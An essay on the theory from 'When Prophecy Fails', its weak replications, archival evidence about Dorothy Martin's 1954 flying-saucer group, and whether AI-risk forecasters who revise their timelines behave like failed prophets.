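# When Prophecies Fail: The Theory, Its Critics, and How AI Risk Communities Handle Missed Predictions

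## The question and the people it concerns

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter claimed that when a group predicts the world will end on a certain date and the date passes, some believers hold the belief more firmly and start to recruit. Their account became the standard one, but *Debunking ‘When Prophecy Fails’* (Jacobine, 2025) shares the abstract of archival research that has since undercut the book's main case. Critics now apply the same idea to people who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. They say the warnings are an end-times prophecy in technical language, and that believers pick a later year when a predicted one passes.

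The comparison fits only if the people who warn about AI predicted something definite enough that an outsider could see it fail, such as a certain kind of machine by a certain year, and the prediction then failed. Afterwards, they must have gone on believing as strongly as before, or more strongly, when the evidence called for less confidence. The full 1956 version also requires that the failure itself led them to seek converts. Somebody who gave a 20% chance to an event that didn't happen does not meet these conditions, and neither does somebody who pushes a forecast back by about as much as the evidence warrants. Growing numbers after a missed date would not be enough to show that the comparison fits either, since newcomers may have joined because the technology improved.

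### The AI risk community

The AI risk community is a loose network of researchers, forecasters, writers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics call them "doomers". The network has no agreed statement of beliefs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), responding in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to claims that their work will destroy the world, complained that they could find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community".

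The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy organisation in Berkeley, is at the pessimistic end. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which fairly summarises their position. Soares said in *The AI doomers are getting doomier*, a 2025 Atlantic article, that "we've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes dated, numerical forecasts. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes all-powerful within a few years and may go on to wipe out humanity.

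Campaigners want governments to pause or stop AI development. The blogger Alex Wennerberg reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) that members of one such group, Stop AI, have been arrested for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and that some lived in homeless shelters after moving to Oakland for the cause. The academics have more reputation to lose and less need for publicity. Geoffrey Hinton holds a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award for helping to found the methods behind current AI, Yoshua Bengio shares the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley wrote a well-known book on the control problem.

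The question also concerns staff at the AI companies who warn about the technology they help to build. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Some staff have resigned, including Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying the companies were "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days (Fortune, 2026).

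These people have staked very different amounts on being right, which matters for the comparison. A protester who has given up a home and a clean record for the cause would find it hard to admit a mistake. Wennerberg is struck by how little the safety researchers resemble her, since they describe possible extinction in guarded, clinical prose and draw charts of it. He thinks this is one reason outsiders doubt their sincerity. It could equally be a reason to expect that they can change their minds more easily, though a career and a circle of friends are also hard to leave.

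They also disagree about the word "doomer". Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI extinction, calls himself "a longtime AI doomer" in Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us” Arguments* and dates his worry to reading Yudkowsky in 2007. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns of serious risks and argues for regulation, but he said on a podcast in July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (Fortune, 2025). Many others prefer to be called advocates of AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces interviews with 20 people who study or promote the subject.

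The forum post *Some reasons to not say doomer* also makes a case against the label, from inside the community. It argues that the word turns "given the evidence I have, I believe this" into a fact about what sort of person someone is. If so, the word could help produce the behaviour critics complain of, because people give up an opinion more easily than an identity. It also groups people who think extinction is likely with those who merely think it plausible enough to spend money preventing.

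### Three claims and the numbers that go with them

Warnings about AI usually run three claims together:

- AI will reach a given level of ability by a given date.
- AI of that kind would be hard to control.
- The result would be a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

The ability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Neither term is precise. Internet of Bugs' *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence both as exceeding every human at almost every mental task and as "smarter than humanity collectively". It illustrates the difference with chess programs, which beat every human at chess but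 took humanity to invent. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because a forecaster who hasn't said which kind of superintelligence they expect can later dispute whether it arrived.

People accept and reject the three claims in different combinations. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, so the question of controlling it does not arise for him. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, by the security scholar Jon Lindsay (2025), puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Many other people worry about control without expecting AGI soon. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told an interviewer for Obsolete that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough for many people to work on the problem.

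A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* sees the same split within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and funds much AI safety work. Some members are convinced that AGI is near. Others think even a small chance of something so important justifies working on it, and the commenter recalls that as late as 2022 a leading book from the movement accepted that AGI might be more than 50 years away. This second group would have little reason to be embarrassed if 2027 passed without AGI.

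So a missed date counts directly against the claim about ability but barely affects the claim about control. Likewise, a machine that arrives on schedule may still be controllable. But an estimate of risk within a set period depends on both claims. Anyone who gives a 10% chance of extinction *within ten years* should lower that figure if the technology turns out to be much further away.

A **timeline** is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability for each year. People tend to reduce it to one date, commonly the median or the mode. The **median** is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The **mode** is the most likely date, which can be years earlier. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives the following probabilities for when AGI will arrive.

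| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 13% | 31% |
| 2029 | 11% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| 2031 | 6% | 57% |
| 2032 | 5% | 62% |
| Later, or never | 38% | |

Her mode is 2027, because no other single year is as likely. Her median is 2030, where the running total first passes 50%. A newspaper could correctly report that she thinks 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, even though she thinks there is an 82% chance that 2027 will pass without it. If it does, and she learns nothing else in the meantime, she removes the 18% she had placed on 2027 and scales up the other probabilities to total 100%, which moves her median to 2032. She has only updated her original forecast to account for the year that passed, but from outside she looks like a prophet postponing the end by two years.

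Real timelines have this lopsided shape. The AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI seems to be taking longer, its uncertainty spreads over more years late in the range, partly because computing power and the human workforce will grow more slowly further out. Reporters have misread such forecasts often enough that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct them.

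**P(doom)** is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The figures collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* run from 10–20% for Hinton and 10–25% for Amodei to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so the figures do not all measure the same thing. Hinton says that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives two figures, 42.22% from its writer's own reasoning and 17.42% once he has taken everything else into account.

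A P(doom) with no deadline cannot fail in any particular year, and a 10% chance of disaster within a decade leaves a 90% chance of none. These people's timelines are therefore a better place to look for failed prophecies.

### Who makes the comparison, and who rejects it

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, is the bluntest. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he describes living in the San Francisco Bay Area among a "millenarian death cult", meaning one that expects a sudden and total transformation of the world. He argues that anxious people have always banded together to foretell an apocalypse, and that this group stands out for the false air of objectivity it gets from charts and simulations. He compares its predictions to those in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which said the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

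Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that AI warnings follow the same sequence as Jewish and Christian end-times stories, from a flawed world through prophecy and tribulation to rescue and paradise. Wikipedia lists more than 200 predicted dates for the end. Thelot concludes that the warnings are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide to policy. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, draws on failed secular predictions, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war.

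This record is a reason to be suspicious of confident predictions of the end. But a list of predicted extinctions could only consist of failures, because nobody would survive a success to add it, and a story's resemblance to Revelation is weak evidence about what a machine will do. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) is just as scornful of what it calls a "parade of prophecies", but still holds that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. Recht's essay ends by calling AI forecasts "design documents", statements of what companies with trillions of dollars intend to build. That complicates the comparison with prophets, who do not normally have such resources to make their predictions come true.

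None of these three writers describes what believers do *after* a date has passed. Internet of Bugs comes closer, charging that however wrong the forecasters are, "they just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct." Its evidence is that the *AI 2027* team said its timelines had grown longer, but a team following new evidence would also revise its dates. A better test is whether the dates move in both directions, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier. Even this is not conclusive, because a person attached to the idea of imminent doom would also welcome a reason to choose an earlier date.

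Russell told Obsolete's interviewer that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence", so a late arrival does not refute it. This answer works well for Russell, but less well for people who publish dates and ask the public to act on them.

It is also an open question whether the forecasts have failed. Late in 2025, most of the people Obsolete interviewed said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year. Since then, AI has produced major breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that the part of this speed-up due to AI itself is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most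 aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They all now think that in 2027 AI will probably become so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers working without AI.

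## Cognitive dissonance and the prediction that believers recruit after failure

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter did not claim that a failed prophecy always makes believers more fervent. In *When Prophecy Fails* they expected this only where five conditions hold:

1. The believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it bears on how he or she acts.
2. The believer has committed to it by taking some important step that is hard to undo, such as leaving a job or giving away savings.
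3. The belief is specific enough, and concerned enough with the real world, for events to refute it clearly.
4. Undeniable evidence against the belief does arrive, and the believer recognises it.
5. The believer has social support from other people who share the belief.

Conviction and commitment make the belief hard to abandon, while a specific prediction and its plain failure push the believer to abandon it. The outcome then depends on social support. A believer alone would probably give up the belief, but people who are among fellow believers after the failure can help one another keep it, and the psychologists expected them to start trying to persuade outsiders.

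These conditions exclude many people one might loosely call failed prophets, including anyone who never acted on the prediction. They also exclude believers who sincerely think nothing has gone wrong, because such believers have no failure to explain.

### Why recruiting should help

The reasoning comes from Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which he set out in full in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Dissonance is the discomfort people supposedly feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (1962), Festinger compared it to hunger, saying that dissonance drives people to change their opinions or behaviour just as hunger drives them to eat. He added that food is easier to find than relief from dissonance, since some opinions and actions are very hard to change.

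On Festinger's definition, two things a person knows or believes are dissonant if, taking those two alone, the opposite of one would follow from the other. His standard example is a smoker who knows that smoking is harmful. The strength of the discomfort depends on how important the conflicting items are, and on how much else the person knows that supports the belief or action in question. For a given belief, let D be the total weight of everything that conflicts with it and C the total weight of everything that fits it, with important items weighing more. The magnitude of the dissonance is the conflicting share:

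D / (D + C)

Festinger gave no scale for the weights and admitted that nobody could list all of a person's beliefs, so any figures can only illustrate how the theory works.

Suppose that, after the predicted date passes, a believer has D = 8 and C = 2. Her dissonance is 8/10, or 0.8. She then wins eight converts, each of whom adds 1 to C, and her dissonance falls to 8/18, or 0.44. D is still 8 because the predicted event still hasn't happened, but C has risen to 10.

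Festinger argued that a convert counts as support because people depend on others' agreement when they cannot check a belief for themselves. Agreement adds little to the belief that grass is green, since anyone can see that it is. But it may be nearly the only support available for the belief that a message came from heaven, or that God called off a disaster at the last minute. Converting a sceptic removes her disbelief from D and adds her agreement to C.

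Each new convert reduces the dissonance by less, however. In the example, the first convert cuts it from 0.80 to 0.73, and the eighth only from 0.47 to 0.44. The believer also has other options, such as reinterpretation, which means keeping a prophecy but changing its supposed meaning, for example from a physical event to a spiritual one.

| What the believer does | D | C | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
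| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Wins eight converts | 8 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Dismisses half of the evidence against the belief | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Reinterprets the prophecy, so that 5 of the 8 points against it now support it | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |

With these invented numbers, a convincing reinterpretation lowers D more than eight converts do, and probably takes less work. Avoiding newspapers and sceptical relatives would stop D from growing but wouldn't reduce it.

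She could also give up the belief. That would end its conflict with the evidence, but if she left her job because of the prophecy, she would have to live with having done so for nothing. Commitment is one of the five conditions because the harder a step is to undo, the more painful it is to admit that the reason for it was false.

Festinger also argued that dissonance has a limit, because once it exceeds the weaker belief's resistance to change, that belief gives way. He thought that someone close to the limit might seek out contrary evidence to hasten the change. A supporter of the theory could therefore explain either a collapse or a surge of belief afterwards. The five conditions make the prediction more definite, but they don't specify how much commitment or social support is enough.

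### Three predictions

The 1956 account combines three predictions about believers who meet the conditions:

- They keep the belief after the failure.
- They hold it more strongly than they did before.
- They recruit more than they did before.

Any of these claims can be wrong even if another is right. For example, a believer might keep the belief with less confidence and never mention it to a stranger again. Thomas Kelly wrote the archival article whose abstract Jacobine shared. He reports that scholars of religion have largely accepted that movements survive failed prophecies, though some doubted the emphasis on recruitment. He disputes the survival claim as well.

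The predictions also need different evidence. An interviewer can find out after the predicted date whether people still believe. Showing that they recruit more requires knowing how much they recruited before, since a group that sought converts all autumn and continues at the same rate in January is not recruiting more.

Stronger belief is the hardest of the three to establish, because the group's membership changes. Imagine a group of ten in which five people are 90% sure of the prophecy and five are 60% sure, for an average of 75%. After the date passes, everyone's confidence drops by ten points, and the five who are now at 50% leave. The remaining members average 80%, so an observer comparing the group before and after would conclude that conviction had risen, although everyone had become less sure. Only a study that follows the same individuals can avoid this mistake.

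### Experiments on lying and essay-writing

Most laboratory research on dissonance has studied conflicts between what people believe and what they have just done. In the best-known experiment, which Festinger ran with James Carlsmith, college students spent an hour on a boring and tiring task. The experimenter then offered each student either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task had been interesting and fun. Afterwards, someone else interviewed the students about what they really thought of it.

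Students who were paid $1 ended up with a clearly better opinion of the session than a control group who had told no lie. Those who were paid $20 changed their opinion much less. Festinger explained that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas a student paid only $1 had little excuse and could ease the discomfort by deciding that the task had been quite enjoyable. Arthur Cohen of New York University found the same pattern when he paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays against their own opinions. The less he paid them, the more their opinions moved towards the position they had argued.

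Festinger also described an experiment in which Jon Jecker of Stanford had high-school girls rate 12 hit records and choose one of two as a gift. Girls who received only the record they chose then rated it higher than before and the rejected one lower. Girls who still had a chance of getting both showed no systematic change. If prophecies work the same way, believers should start to justify themselves only after the failure is clear, which fits the condition that they must recognise the failure.

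Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, traces how choice became central to the theory during the 1960s. In the version now called **induced compliance**, participants write an essay against their own view. The experimenter reminds half of them that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Someone who chose freely cannot blame the experimenter, so she should feel more dissonance and change her opinion more.

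Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, put this to the largest test so far, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only 30 participants, and they fixed their methods and main analyses before collecting any data. The procedure had five steps:

1. At least a week beforehand, students at 37 of the laboratories rated several university policies on a nine-point scale. One of them was the topic of the later essay, which at nearly all the universities was a rise in tuition fees.
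2. In the laboratory, after an unrelated task, students read that a university committee was considering the policy. It already had the arguments against and now wanted arguments in favour. A control group read that the committee wanted suggestions for other policies to look into.
3. The experimenter told the low-choice group to begin. Students in the high-choice group and the control group heard that taking part was "completely up to you", agreed aloud, and signed a form.
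4. The students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.
5. They rated the policy again, and then reported how free they had felt to refuse and how they had felt while writing.

The researchers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose, among others. This left 3,822 people for the main comparison and 2,724 with ratings from both before and after.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Average rise in support |
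|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The two groups who argued for the policy ended up 0.03 standard deviations apart, in the opposite direction to the one predicted, whereas the reported effect in the 1983 experiment was 2.4. Arguing for the policy had a small effect, leaving those students 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than the control group. Their support rose by one point, but support in the control group also rose by about half a point without such an essay, so the essay accounts for only about half of the rise. The students who argued for the policy still firmly opposed it on average, with a mean rating of 2.6 out of 9.

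Students who argued against their own view also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the control group, as the theory predicts. Within the high-choice group, though, those who felt worst ended up *less* favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort changes minds. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they did not design the study to test it. Perhaps the strongest opponents found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments, which would not require dissonance.

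### The replies

Dissonance researchers objected that the study was a poor test of the role of choice. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice group rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so these students may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free students said they had felt. Among students who wrote against their own view, only those who reported high freedom moved towards the essay's position.

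This is a reasonable point, but it weakens the experimental case because the reanalysis no longer compares randomly assigned groups. In *When Replication Fails*, a response to the critics, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) suggest that students with strong opinions may have both felt less free to write the essay and been less likely to change their minds. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the original researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting the theory.

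The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that the short unrelated task at the start might have prevented the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are almost always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby, so an effect that such a task could prevent would hardly ever occur in ordinary life. The same reply would apply to anyone who used the effect to explain how believers in a crowded living room act on the night their prophecy fails.

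They do not think they have disproved the theory, and the result is less damaging to Festinger's original version, in which conflict mattered more than choice. More broadly, they criticize the quality of the earlier evidence. They found 104 previous experiments that varied choice and used this kind of essay, with an average of about 17 people per group. An experiment would need 86 per group to have even an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in social psychology. None of the 104 had a plan registered in advance. Research on other kinds of dissonance may be more reliable. Buttlar and colleagues report that a registered replication reproduced the result of a study of people who care about animals but eat meat.

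### The backfire effect

A second line of research comes closer to failed prophecy because its participants see evidence against something they believe. The **backfire effect** is the claim that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. The idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions included a correction citing an official report. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not read it.

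Larger studies have rarely found anything similar. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They deliberately included divisive issues where the effect would be expected, but no correction produced it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backlash in the three large survey experiments reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). People typically moved somewhat towards the evidence, even when they disliked it.

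Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), a study of Donald Trump's supporters. Supporters who read corrections of his claims about crime and unemployment had more accurate beliefs about both afterwards, but thought hardly any less of him. After a failed prophecy, followers might similarly readily admit that the date was wrong and still trust the person who announced it. That would show loyalty to a leader, and perhaps poor judgement, but not a stronger belief in the prophecy.

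### Applying this to committed groups

The people in these experiments met few of the five conditions. A student who spends five minutes defending higher fees has not left a job for the cause and can oppose them again the same afternoon. A survey respondent reads a correction alone, with no fellow believers to help explain it away. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter would have expected most such people to accept the evidence, so the absence of a backfire effect among them does not refute the 1956 prediction. Averages over thousands of respondents could also miss a few people whose belief grew stronger.

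The same differences weaken the support that laboratory successes give the theory. Even if the $1 experiment had replicated every time, it would have shown only that people adjust a mild opinion about a dull hour to fit something they have said. That is weak evidence that a failed prediction of the end of the world makes a group believe in it more firmly.

The larger studies do change the starting assumption, because most people seem to move at least a little towards evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Someone who thinks a particular group did the opposite should therefore have to offer more than a reference to cognitive dissonance, ideally records of what the same members believed before and after.

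These experiments offer almost no guidance on recruitment. The students in the $1 experiment misled the next participant because the experimenter asked them to, before their opinions had changed. Nobody in the essay or correction studies had a chance to seek converts, so the recruitment prediction, the most distinctive of the three, depends almost entirely on observations of real groups.

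## The 1954 flying saucer group: what the book reported and what the archive shows

The best-known observations of believers recruiting after a failed prophecy come from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a 54-year-old housewife in Oak Park, outside Chicago. Martin believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter read about her in a local newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

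*When Prophecy Fails* reported that the most committed followers kept their faith when no flood came, and that the group, which had avoided publicity, began to seek it. Thomas Kelly, a political scientist by training who wrote the archival article, thinks almost all of this is wrong. He explains in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that he read the book out of personal interest and grew suspicious because its anecdotes often seemed to undermine its thesis. Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan include a recently unsealed box of the observers' notes, transcripts and telephone logs. Kelly has put redacted copies of his archival sources online so other scholars can check his reading.

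### The believers and how sure they were

Martin relied most on Charles and Lillian Laughead, a married couple from East Lansing, Michigan, who had been medical missionaries in Egypt before turning to flying saucers and the occult. Charles, a doctor at Michigan State's student health centre, became her spokesman. According to Chicago magazine, the Chicago Tribune reported in December 1954 that he expected a tidal wave, volcanic activity and a rise in the ground from Hudson Bay to the Gulf of Mexico. Michigan State dismissed him that month for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. Other followers had left jobs, neglected their studies or given away possessions, so at least some of them had made the kind of commitment the theory requires.

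The psychologists counted 33 people at the East Lansing meetings and rated eight as heavily committed and seven as somewhat doubtful. They wrote that the other 18 could "hardly be called members". They also described people leaving as one promised saucer after another failed to appear, including a newcomer who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back.

Festinger told the story differently a year later in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*. He wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 people "believed completely" in her messages and that scepticism was "quite rare". He added that after the prophecy failed, their conviction did not seem to waver, "at least on the surface". The two counts may not cover the same people, since Martin held her own meetings in Oak Park. Even so, it is hard to see how nearly everyone could have believed completely when one of the two branches had so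 many doubters.

The psychologists made their prediction only about committed believers with support from others, so the desertions described in the 1956 book don't undermine its thesis, although Kelly argues that they do. The 1957 version is the more serious problem, because Festinger left out the doubters and deserters while using the story to support a general theory.

### Recruiting before the flood

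The psychologists described only two press announcements, in August and September, and a few public talks in the months before the flood date, followed by a retreat into secrecy. Kelly found that the group did much more outreach in those months.

| Date in 1954 | Attempts to spread the message |
|---|---|
| April and May | Martin writes messages in which aliens tell her to look for followers and "spread the news". |
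| May | Charles Laughead publishes a message, almost certainly one of Martin's, in *Roundhouse*, magazine. It calls for gathering people to hear about the "Saucer People". |
| August to October | Laughead sends an announcement to more than 50 editors and publishers. The psychologists reported that nobody printed it, but *Roundhouse* did so in September and printed a sequel in October. The first announcement promised a book of Martin's teachings. |
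| Before the flood date | Martin tries to win over high-school students, which brings complaints from parents and trouble with the police. She tells observers that her job until the cataclysm is to gather in new followers. |
| 17 December | The group waits for a saucer in Martin's back garden. None comes. |
| 18 December | Riecken writes that newspaper publicity has led to "a great deal of proselytizing". |
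| 19 December | The psychologists note that Martin is passing callers to "lieutenants" because she has too much to do. |

Martin also said that the aliens had given the Laugheads jobs. Lillian was to send copies of the messages to every flying saucer club they could reach, and Charles was to organise the publicity. Undated notes from before the predicted flood date describe Charles and several others trying to win over five teenage visitors. Charles told them that only 144,000 people would be saved, looked them in the eye and pointed out how select a group that was. Festinger and Schachter called it "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

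This evidence refutes the claim that the group made one brief effort and then went quiet, though some of it is weaker than Kelly suggests. He counts an October magazine article in which Martin described a UFO she said she had seen in 1918, which was publicity but hardly an attempt to recruit people to the flood prophecy. The notes of 18 and 19 December are also ambiguous, because a saucer had already failed to arrive on the 17th and the psychologists treated what followed that disappointment as early support for their theory.

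Kelly objects that the psychologists moved the line between little and active recruiting to suit the data, and he gives a good example. In early December a salesman of cemetery plots called at the house, and Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to him. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half. The psychologists placed the salesman's visit in the period of little recruiting but cited the sergeant's as an example of the group's new energy.

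Newspaper coverage complicates both accounts, because it had made the group notorious by 18 December and more people were calling whether or not the members had become keener to convert them. Riecken wrote that nobody in the group had gone out looking for recruits, although they readily accepted those who came. Kelly shows that the group recruited far more before the prophecy failed than readers of the book would think, but recruiting could still have increased afterwards. Neither he nor the psychologists counted the group's approaches to outsiders in the weeks before and after the failure.

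### Brother Henry and the other observers

The psychologists admitted in the book that their presence had probably affected the group, but said they had stayed as passive as they could. Riecken's position in the group makes this hard to accept. At a meeting in November, Martin had everyone meditate until he arrived. She introduced him as "Brother Henry", a title she gave to nobody else present, and asked whether he had a message. In early December she told him that no one was to contradict him. According to Kelly, who used ChatGPT to transcribe Martin's faded handwriting, she named Riecken as God's favourite son in a message dated 19 December.

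Riecken encouraged this by telling one follower that he belonged to two spiritual brotherhoods. He wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any kind of message. Years later, in an essay in memory of Schachter, Festinger recalled only that people had begun to see Riecken "almost as a minor leader".

The paid observers also invented supernatural experiences. Elizabeth Williams, who joined in East Lansing, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a shining man who rescued her from a flood. She played up the flood in later tellings after seeing that it impressed people. Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her beliefs. Williams later pretended to write messages from aliens for a woman in the group whom she disliked, and regretted not having more inside information to make the act convincing.

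According to The Debrief, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group's members. Under the theory, believers need the support of others to keep a failed belief. The researchers were supplying part of that support, which affects the study's result as well as its ethics.

The researchers' interference in a child welfare inquiry was worse. Before the flood date, Charles Laughead's sister feared the couple's obsession was leading them to neglect their children and asked for a social worker to visit. A psychologist from Michigan State came to the house, where Williams was looking after the children. Williams said she was a covert researcher with support from senior people at the university, and told the psychologist to stop investigating. One of those senior people then told the psychologist to drop the case.

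After the flood failed to come, a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter while it considered an accusation that her father was insane. The eldest daughter wanted to go to Chicago to fetch her parents. Williams and Nall, worried about their own legal position, invoked Sananda, the group's name for Jesus, to keep her in Michigan. The Laugheads' son planned to take his little sister to Chicago, so Nall took him for a drive, partly to give the court officer time to arrive. The observers had first obstructed the authorities and then helped them, both times without telling the family who they were.

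### The night of waiting

Martin told her followers that a visitor would come at midnight on 20 December and lead them to a saucer. They had practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed all the metal from their clothes. At midnight, somebody noticed that another clock was ten minutes behind, so they waited for that one too. Nobody arrived. Martin wrote down a message meant to save the prophecy, but it didn't settle the matter. Towards five in the morning she wrote another, saying that God had spared the world because the little group had spread so much light by sitting there all night. She suggested giving this message, which became known as the Christmas message, to the newspapers.

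According to his and Festinger's notes on that night, Riecken did much more than a passive observer should. He pressed the others to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first explanation. Then he walked out, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken later wrote that he had "precipitated" quite a scene indoors, where Martin wept and pleaded with people to stay together.

Outside, Riecken said he was struggling to believe and asked Laughead for help. Laughead gave a long speech about what he had given up for the prophecy. "I've cut every bridge," he said, and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken thanked him, went back inside looking ecstatic, and announced that all his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the whole episode, from Martin's despair to the Christmas message.

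That goes a little too far. Riecken very likely affected when Martin wrote the second message, and by ridiculing the first he gave her a reason to replace it. But she had written the first without his encouragement, so she was already trying to rescue the prophecy. Riecken also didn't tell Laughead to say that he had given up too much to doubt. Laughead's speech is still the best evidence in the story for the psychologists' idea that commitment makes a belief hard to abandon. But he was reassuring Riecken, whom the group revered and who had just begged for help, so he had a reason to sound more certain than he was. Laughead also said that he would go on believing even if the group had to tell the press the next day that they had been wrong.

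### The newspapers and the break-up

On 21 December the group telephoned newspapers and offered interviews, which they had mostly refused until then. They also announced that they would sing carols outside on Christmas Eve and hope for a late visit from the aliens. About 200 rowdy spectators came, but no saucer appeared. The psychologists based their claim that the group recruited more mainly on this sudden eagerness to talk to the press.

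Kelly offers a more ordinary explanation. Before the 21st, the members were busy preparing to leave the planet and had little reason to talk to reporters who made fun of them. Afterwards, they were still on Earth and still being mocked, and they wanted to give their side. This could explain the interviews, but it explains the carols less well, because people who only wanted to stop the ridicule would have been unlikely to invite the press to watch for another saucer.

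Whatever the motive, the burst of activity was short. Marsh Ray, another paid observer, first visited on Christmas Day. He reported that nobody was leading the group and that he saw no recruiting. The members were waiting for a sign, and they hoped he might be it. Martin asked him to bless the meal and told him his visit had made it their happiest Christmas.

Two days later, Martin's husband told everyone to leave because the police were coming. The Oak Park River Forest Museum reports that the police chief had considered charging Martin with inciting a riot and contributing to the delinquency of minors, since some neighbourhood children she had talked to were having trouble sleeping. He dropped the matter when her husband agreed to have her placed under psychiatric care outside Illinois. Martin and a few others hid for a time in the suburb of Winnetka, and the group dispersed.

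The psychologists blamed this legal trouble for the end of the movement and suggested that it might otherwise have spread. Kelly blames the loss of faith. The break-up fits both explanations, because legal trouble could break up a group even if its members still believed. Ray's report from Christmas Day supports Kelly's explanation better, since the recruiting had apparently stopped before the police drove anyone out of the house.

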